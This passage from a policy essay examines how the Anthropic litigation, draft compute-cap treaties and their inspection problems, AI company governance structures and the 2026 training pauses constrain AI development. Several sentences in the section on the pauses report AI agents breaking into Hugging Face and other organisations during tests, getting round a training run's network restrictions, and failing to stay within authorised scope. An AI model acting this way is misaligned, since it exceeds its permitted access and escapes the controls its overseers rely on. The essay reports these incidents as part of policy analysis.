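Lin's injunction came 27 days after the first orders. By then contractors were already reviewing their use of Claude, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the orders. Lin's final ruling took six months.

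On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Department acquires AI "during an active military conflict". The court did speed up the case, but the 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended at the beginning of September, more than three weeks before the ruling. Even if the panel had ruled for Anthropic, much of the removal might already have happened. The D.C. Circuit's handling of the case is close to what Posner and Vermeule expect of judges in emergencies, although they would not have predicted Lin's ruling.

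Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. But Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest of the orders for most of the period, so the valuation doesn't show that the orders were harmless. Lin had made the same point about the company's growing revenue.

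In the California case, Lin declared the orders unlawful, set aside the designation and barred officials from enforcing them, but she imposed no fine, so the government lost little beyond the orders themselves. Detection was certain (p = 1), since the president and Hegseth had announced the orders on social media. Even so, under the compliance condition, a government still has reason to try such an order if the worst likely result is that a judge cancels it. The injunction did reduce the government's gain, because the boycott never took full effect.

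These results come from one company's dispute in one country over less than a year, so they cannot show how often a constitution restrains a government that wants an AI model. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, and federal judges have life tenure. A smaller supplier might have given in before the deadline, and a Chinese company would have had no court that could strike down a statute. The Department could also turn to what Hegseth called "many other vendors". If only one company had a suitable model, the Department would lose more by excluding it and would have more reason to threaten compulsion under the Defense Production Act.

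### Pressure that is harder to challenge

The export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone, did more immediate damage than the February orders. The controls lasted eighteen days. Lin's injunction had come seventeen days after Anthropic sued, so a lawsuit filed on the day the controls were imposed and decided at the same speed would have restored access one day before the government did. It would also have been harder to win, because judicial review of export controls is limited.

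In February officials objected to a developer's restrictions on what its customers could do with a model, and in June they restricted the customers themselves. In both cases the government wanted the final decision. It used procurement law in February and trade law in June, and the company's chances in court depended heavily on which law the government used.

The government has not published its framework for reviewing AI models, so a developer can hardly prove that officials have broken the framework's rules, and other companies cannot support the developer over a breach they don't recognise. Publishing the framework would give a court and the developer's competitors something to compare an official's demands with, though it would not make the framework fair.

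Equity stakes like the one in Intel give a company even less to challenge in court, because a government that holds shares can press for different terms of use as an investor, without issuing an order.

Talk of using the Defense Production Act at Nvidia was also reported in 2026 and then denied, so it is poor evidence of what officials intended. But companies can respond to a threat without waiting for a formal order, and Hegseth himself threatened to use the Act at a meeting with Anthropic. A detailed account of that meeting exists because Anthropic refused his terms and its head of policy described the conversation to a court. If the company had agreed, the two restrictions would have been removed from a contract and there would have been no court case.

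## What AI treaties would require and whether a breach would be seen

Officials announced the American government's orders against Anthropic in 2026, but a state that broke a treaty on AI would probably do so in secret. Other governments could punish it only if they found out, so compliance depends heavily on the chance of detection, which is p in the compliance condition. No treaty in force in December 2026 caps the compute a state may use to train AI, so the evidence comes from draft treaties and the history of arms control.

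### A draft ban on large training runs

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They fear such a system would cause human extinction, and would keep the ban, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. They accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

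| Training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer submits code and data in advance, uses only approved methods and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would have been illegal under the draft. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Because many of their weights are public, the draft lets people keep using these models and restricts only further training.

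### Registering the chips

Under the draft, governments have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a site that the treaty's technical staff can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Governments update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners keep legal title to their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are. The technical staff also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would rarely get permission to sell them to non-members, which gives other states a reason to join.

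A cap on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They would also ban research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The United States might also be unable to comply with this part of a treaty, because its courts presume that bans on publishing research are unconstitutional.

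### Who decides, and what happens to a violator

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first make up the council. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto a decision by the technical staff. The veto would cover "challenge" inspections, which are visits at short notice to a suspected site, so each government could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues rely instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical staff learned.

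The council could order extra monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions, but again only by consensus. A single government with credible evidence could act without the council's permission and, after trying milder measures if there was time, sabotage another country's computers, seize its chips or bomb a data centre. Small countries would thus face something like Hobbes's sovereign, while the United States and China would restrain each other only through the threat of retaliation.

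These penalties also apply to countries that never joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent, so an attack on a non-member would need some other legal basis. Scher and colleagues invoke self-defence, but lawyers dispute whether it covers a threat that is not yet imminent.

### An earlier cap, and a proposal based on access to chips

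*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. States would regulate models above 10²¹ operations, report their own large concentrations of chips, and negotiate later about an agency to check the reports. This draft is stricter in one respect than the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, because it forbids states to possess or use a model above the cap as well as to train one. Governments would have to delete their best models, and no inspector could confirm that they had kept no copies. The 2025 draft avoids this problem by leaving existing models alone.

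Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, proposed a less restrictive system in 2025. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an international agency would certify the regulations. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. He also suggested that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project. Access to chips is a strong incentive for countries that import them, but a much weaker one for the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. The incentive will also weaken for China as Chinese factories improve.

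### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it sets no limit on compute and lets members exempt their national security work. Negotiations between the United States and China matter more for frontier AI. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

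In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency said more generally that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

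None of this limits what either country may build. The warning channel depends on governments reporting their own accidents, and the China specialist Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that they first need domestic rules requiring companies to report theirs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The promise on military decisions would be nearly impossible to check from outside, because a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target.

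### Counting the chips

Checking a compute cap starts with counting a country's chips. Governments can require owners to report their chips and compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites show large buildings, power lines and waste heat. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a group of chips needs to reach the banned level, along with their timetable for registering groups of that size.

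| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered after the treaty starts | Satellites useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The deadlines leave a violator little time only if the chip count is nearly complete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1% of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in 12 days. An accurate count would show the most computation a country could do without revealing what it had computed.

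### Inspecting and monitoring data centres

An inspector inside a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with the register. The draft treaty requires a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, and lets officials from another country watch the exits in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. A day is too short to empty a large data centre but long enough to delete the records of a forbidden job. An inspection therefore gives good evidence about what equipment is there, but weaker evidence about how it was used.

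Inspectors can monitor a data centre remotely between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already operates more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. In a data centre, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved the hardware, and sensors can record power, heat and the traffic between chips. This traffic is much heavier during training than when chips run a finished model, so the operator could also install slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Scher and colleagues warn that the difference in traffic depends on the algorithms of 2025, and their draft bans research into training over slow connections partly for this reason. Monitoring equipment can show that a data centre is probably training something, but not which model or for what purpose.

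### Repeating the declared work

Inspectors can learn more by recomputing some of the declared work. Suppose an operator declares a training run and hands over the program, the data, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspectors pick an interval at random, load the weights from its start onto chips they trust, and run the same program on the same data. If the declaration is true, they should end up with nearly the same weights as the operator. They have to allow for small differences because chips can round numbers differently.

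Inspectors do not need to repeat every interval of a declared job. If 5% of the intervals are false, n random checks have a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of catching at least one, or about 92% for 50 checks. A violator would therefore do better to leave a job out of the declaration than to describe it falsely.

To catch omissions, inspectors have to account for all the chips' time. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days in each 90-day reporting period. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a banned run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 11,700 chip-days, or 1.3% of the total. Faults and maintenance can easily take more time than that. The operator could claim the chips were idle, and inspectors would need reliable power readings to contradict that claim.

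Together, these methods could make it hard to misuse a large registered data centre, but they don't cover chips missing from the register.

### Why nobody can rule out a hidden copy of the weights

Copying model weights leaves no shortfall for inspectors to detect, unlike removing plutonium from a nuclear plant. If the plant had 100 kilograms and inspectors now weigh 92, someone has to explain where the other 8 went. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could search every registered data centre and still miss a copy on a drive in an office safe.

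The other methods cannot rule out a hidden copy either. A cryptographic hash can confirm that the file on a machine is the agreed model, but not what files are on other machines. Recomputation can confirm how a developer produced the weights, but not who copied them afterwards. A witness might reveal a hidden copy, but the absence of witnesses does not prove that there is none.

Running a stolen model at large scale takes many chips, so compute checks can still limit it, but they would miss small-scale use. The draft treaty leaves a group of chips unmonitored if it is no more powerful than 16 H100s and has no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The terabyte model would fit in that memory, so a government could legally own the hardware and secretly run a copy for a few analysts or hackers. A model with several trillion weights would not fit unless someone compressed it.

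A treaty on model weights could plausibly cover large-scale use but not possession. An intelligence agency may need very little compute to use a model for one cyberattack, so checks on compute offer little protection against such an attack.

### Borrowing tools from nuclear inspectors

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an equivalent of each for compute and for model development. For each equivalent, she assessed how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start.

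Among the tools, she gives a high rating to a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports from AI developers get a medium rating, because companies already publish some safety information but can stop doing so. A compulsory, itemised list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand it.

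These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but they show how far governments are from an enforceable cap. The easiest tool to build is the least likely to find something a state is hiding. Scher and colleagues' treaty would need the hardware list within its first 120 days, but Krawec rates the list as least feasible in the short term.

### Who should do the inspecting

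In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the Uppsala researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They recorded whether the parties inspected each other or used an institution's staff. Treaties between two states used institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, and treaties with more members used them 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did.

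All ten clauses in the database that protect a state's spy satellites and other surveillance from interference are in two-party treaties. But Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has many members but has never entered into force, so the count may depend on how the database classifies clauses. The figures describe what governments wrote into treaties, not which inspectors caught more violators.

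Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that monitors compute continuously, with unusual readings automatically triggering a challenge inspection. No state would then have to make an accusation, which states have been unwilling to do when the violator has a powerful protector. Scher and colleagues' council would have this problem, since its only members are the powerful states. Even with an automatic trigger, a government could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

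Staffing such an organisation would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI methods also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

### Better detection also exposes more secrets

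In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

An essay on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that AI treaties would face a worse version of this problem. It considers an agreement milder than a cap, under which the United States and China could train large models if they declared the runs and accepted monitoring. The same data centre may serve commercial customers, spies and the armed forces. To tell permitted work from an undeclared training run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they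 are used. That information also reveals how fast the country could mobilise its compute and which sites matter to its military.

According to the essay, better AI makes the problem worse because it helps a monitor not only find hidden training runs but also work out unrelated secrets from the same data. A government has to worry about what a rival will be able to infer years later from records the rival collects today. If the parties respond by sharing less, each becomes less certain that the other is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that uncertainty to demand more inspections.

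The essay's remedy is "filterability", which means designing a check so that it reveals only whether a state is complying, and so that the inspected state can see what the monitor collected. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came close to this. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. This worked because missiles are large. A forbidden training run has no comparable outward sign, and the resulting model weights could leave the building over a network cable or on a drive in someone's pocket.

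Designers of AI treaties have proposed ways to partly limit what inspectors learn. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take storage devices out of a data centre, and would log their access to data and use more automated checks at military sites. Secure chips and treaty-following agents could also reduce what inspectors need to see, but neither is reliable enough yet. The draft treaty would also forbid its technical staff to withhold any information from the United States or China, which rules out filtering. This openness would help two suspicious governments trust the findings, but each would learn a great deal about the other's data centres.

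The objection is most convincing for military sites and for checks that reveal a company's code, and less so for counts of large civilian data centres, whose size and power use are often already public.

### Breaches that stayed hidden

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned such weapons completely. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the convention's official copies, but it was building the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons plant, but the convention had no inspectors, and a complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned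 the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, yet most of its secrets lasted for well over a decade. An AI treaty that relies on informers could therefore miss a breach, although Scher and colleagues reason that even a carefully divided secret project would involve many people and that some of them would talk. A large data centre is easier to spot than a biological laboratory because it needs so much power and such specialised chips, but an effort to copy and run somebody else's weights would be far smaller than Biopreparat.

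The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all its members' declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They have been much less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks from 2017 onwards. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. This suggests that a register of AI data centres could work well for the sites on it and still miss the few that matter most.

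North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The inspectors caught the discrepancy partly because plutonium leaves physical traces, which a copied file of model weights does not.

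### What the law allows after a breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, other parties can respond to a material breach, which means an unlawful rejection of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend or end the agreement. If there are more parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement. A single state may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret arms programme might. It must first notify the others and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency.

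The convention's main remedy is therefore that the other parties may stop complying too, which is the remedy self-enforcing treaties rely on. If a country secretly trained a banned model, its rivals would be free to train their own. This would be a real loss for a violator that values their restraint, but a small one if the violator already has a long lead.

### Leaving without a breach

A state can also leave a treaty lawfully. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave in the way the treaty specifies, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no provision for leaving, Article 56 generally forbids it unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Article 70 releases a departing state from future duties but not from responsibility for earlier breaches.

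In an undetected breach, the probability of detection (p) is low. In a lawful withdrawal, p is 1 because the state announces what it is doing, but the state's loss (L) may be close to zero because it has broken no promise. Inspection can help detect breaches, but it does not increase what a state loses by withdrawing lawfully.

North Korea had already breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause. The clause lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one more day was necessary. The other members have never settled whether that was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite Security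 Council sanctions.

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned and giving six months' notice. Russia denied the breach. Detecting the violation led to the end of the limit for both countries and did not bring Russia back into compliance.

Neither the United States nor Russia withdrew from New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, but they stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ.

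Scher and colleagues try to make their proposed treaty hard to leave. It has no expiry date, and a departing state must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This last condition matters most because, by their figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the banned level, in about 12 days. If a country kept its chips until the notice ran out, the others would have a year's warning but no more control than before. But the chips would still be on the departing country's territory, and it could refuse to hand them over, just as North Korea refused to admit inspectors.

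They suggest that the parties could instead put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the chips if the owner left the treaty. The host would then hold the chips in an emergency, and the owner would have to trust it. That would be hard to reconcile with American policy at the end of 2026. On 20 November, when he announced joint guardrails with China, Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

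## Whether private holders keep limits set by themselves or by law

No treaty caps the compute that AI companies may use, so the limits on them come from domestic statutes and from their own charters and policies. Companies should be easier to bind than states, because a government can fine a company and send officers to enforce a court order. But a company can repeal a limit it sets for itself, just as Hobbes's sovereign can repeal any law he has made. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to address this by giving someone other than their investors power over the board.

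### How a company can bind itself

Shareholders of an ordinary American company can elect, remove and sue its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that these powers push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. A company can reduce that pressure by becoming a public benefit corporation under Delaware law and writing a mission into its charter. Its directors must then balance profit against the mission and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

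A mission clause lets directors put safety before profit but hardly obliges them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on an exchange, $2 million in shares if that is less. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* gives Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion, which made a 2% stake worth about $19 billion. The company's stock market listing in November therefore allowed many more investors to sue. But most of them bought shares to make money, and they seem more likely to complain of too much caution than too little. Judges also usually defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal stake. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot sue under the clause.

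The table compares a mission clause with the other ways in which AI companies have tried to bind themselves.

| Device | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission clause in the charter | Directors plus a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter demands more | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Non-profit that controls the company | The non-profit's directors, within charity law | State attorneys general |
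| Trust that elects directors | Trustees together with the board or the shareholders; at Anthropic, also a large enough majority of shareholders alone | Trustees, by replacing directors |
| Published safety policy | The company | The company's board, and state officials where a statute makes the company follow its policy |

### OpenAI's non-profit parent

In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the authority to fire him and no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI employees, who held valuable shares, pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

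At OpenAI, the kind of refusal that Hampton described helped the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him, but they could not make anyone work for his successor, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board gave way.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation initially owned about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the reorganisation in court, but agreed not to object in return for conditions. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and the company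 must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its structure.

A state attorney general can enforce OpenAI's mission, and few self-made limits have an enforcer outside the company's control. However, the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of the company it oversees had nearly the same members when the new structure took effect, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorney general may learn about a bad safety decision only after the model has been released.

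Private plaintiffs have had less success. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from its charitable purpose. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, a California jury dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering, which Altman says will not happen before 2027. Until the filing becomes public, outsiders cannot check how voting rights would work after a listing.

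### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to install directors willing to do it.

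The prospectus for the November listing shows how much power others have.

| Share class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors, and generally votes on nothing else |
| F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, and the founders' own holdings | The remaining 49.9% |
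| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters |

Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to use their single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four people can therefore outvote all other shareholders on ordinary questions. The blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can also overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees' voting power on such special matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

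Anthropic called the trust an experiment and designed it from the start so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. The required majority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). But if founders and employees can reach that majority together, the trust protects the mission from investors much better than from the people who run the company. The trustees and founders are not known to have clashed publicly, so it is hard to say whether the trustees would use their powers.

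Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and a long pause might cause Anthropic to miss them. Anthropic could probably manage without that money, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Its computing bill is a bigger problem. According to the Wall Street Journal's reading of the prospectus, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has cloud agreements worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, whether or not Anthropic trains anything. It could use idle training chips to serve customers, but only if enough customers wanted the older models.

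The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This makes it harder for a buyer to take over the board quickly. The founders will also no longer form a rival voting bloc to the trust, but thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

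### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. The company removed that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

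Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It had hoped that its original policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, but the political climate had turned against regulation. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

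This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company reduces the danger only if its competitors do not take its customers and carry on. An honest statement that the company will not stop alone is also more useful to regulators than a promise it would break under pressure. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition made pausing more expensive. If every developer agrees to pause only when it is ahead, the developers who are behind never have to stop, and the leader has to stop only while its lead is large.

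The episode fits the compliance condition closely. Nobody outside Anthropic could sue to keep the pledge in place, so L was little more than reputational damage. G was large and growing. According to thezvi, the prospectus treats AI systems that help build their successors as central to the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without them. The prospectus also commits the company to hosting outside evaluators, but makes slower development depend on the rest of the industry.

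### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some work later that year. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking ability.

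Enforceable commitments explain very little of these pauses. OpenAI's published safety framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level, and in early August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level for hacking. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to pause, but the company itself decided whether the condition applied, how long to stop and when to restart. Anthropic had dropped its pledge six months earlier and paused anyway. That is better evidence that a company acted on its own judgement, though Anthropic's models had just broken into other people's computers, and the risk of lawsuits may also have influenced its decision.

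In an open letter in late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also asked the US government to support international work on pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Hampton's argument suggests that their views carry weight even if they have no vote.

OpenAI was under closer government scrutiny when it paused for the second time. On 20 September an agent got round the network restrictions on a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. By then a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had been investigating the large AI developers for weeks. OpenAI announced the pause as its own decision, but it would have expected a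 harsher response to another incident. It is hard to separate the company's own judgement from outside pressure, because the pressure changes what a sensible company would decide.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like ordinary commercial caution. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release the model in October because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Business customers do not want a program that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back. It also had fairly little to lose commercially by waiting. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that growth accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. By November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra.

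The August pauses lasted weeks, and the two rivals paused at about the same time, so neither fell far behind the other. A harder test would be for one company to stop for six months while its competitor carried on. Anthropic's February policy rules out such a pause unless the company has a large lead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump called "morally binding". A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, assesses the accord in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire. When the committee allows a purchase on conditions, the law requires the agreement to be effective, verifiable,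 monitorable and enforceable.

An effective agreement changes what the parties do. The Accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and then lists four layers of controls and audits. Because this only states a belief, a company that implements none of them has not broken its word. The Accord also does not change the companies' commercial reasons for building more powerful systems.

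A claim can be verified only if it could turn out to be false. The former negotiator says this is why any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from an investment agreement. The companies do use "will" once, when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An outsider could check whether they had met, but they might meet without producing a standard.

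Monitoring means continuing to check compliance after an agreement is signed. Trump said the Accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". External audits could provide some monitoring if the auditors had a right to see the company's records and did not depend on its goodwill for their next contract.

The Accord is weakest on enforcement, since it lacks the force of a law or an executive order. Foreign-investment agreements, by contrast, carry penalties. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking the agreement that had allowed its merger with Sprint.

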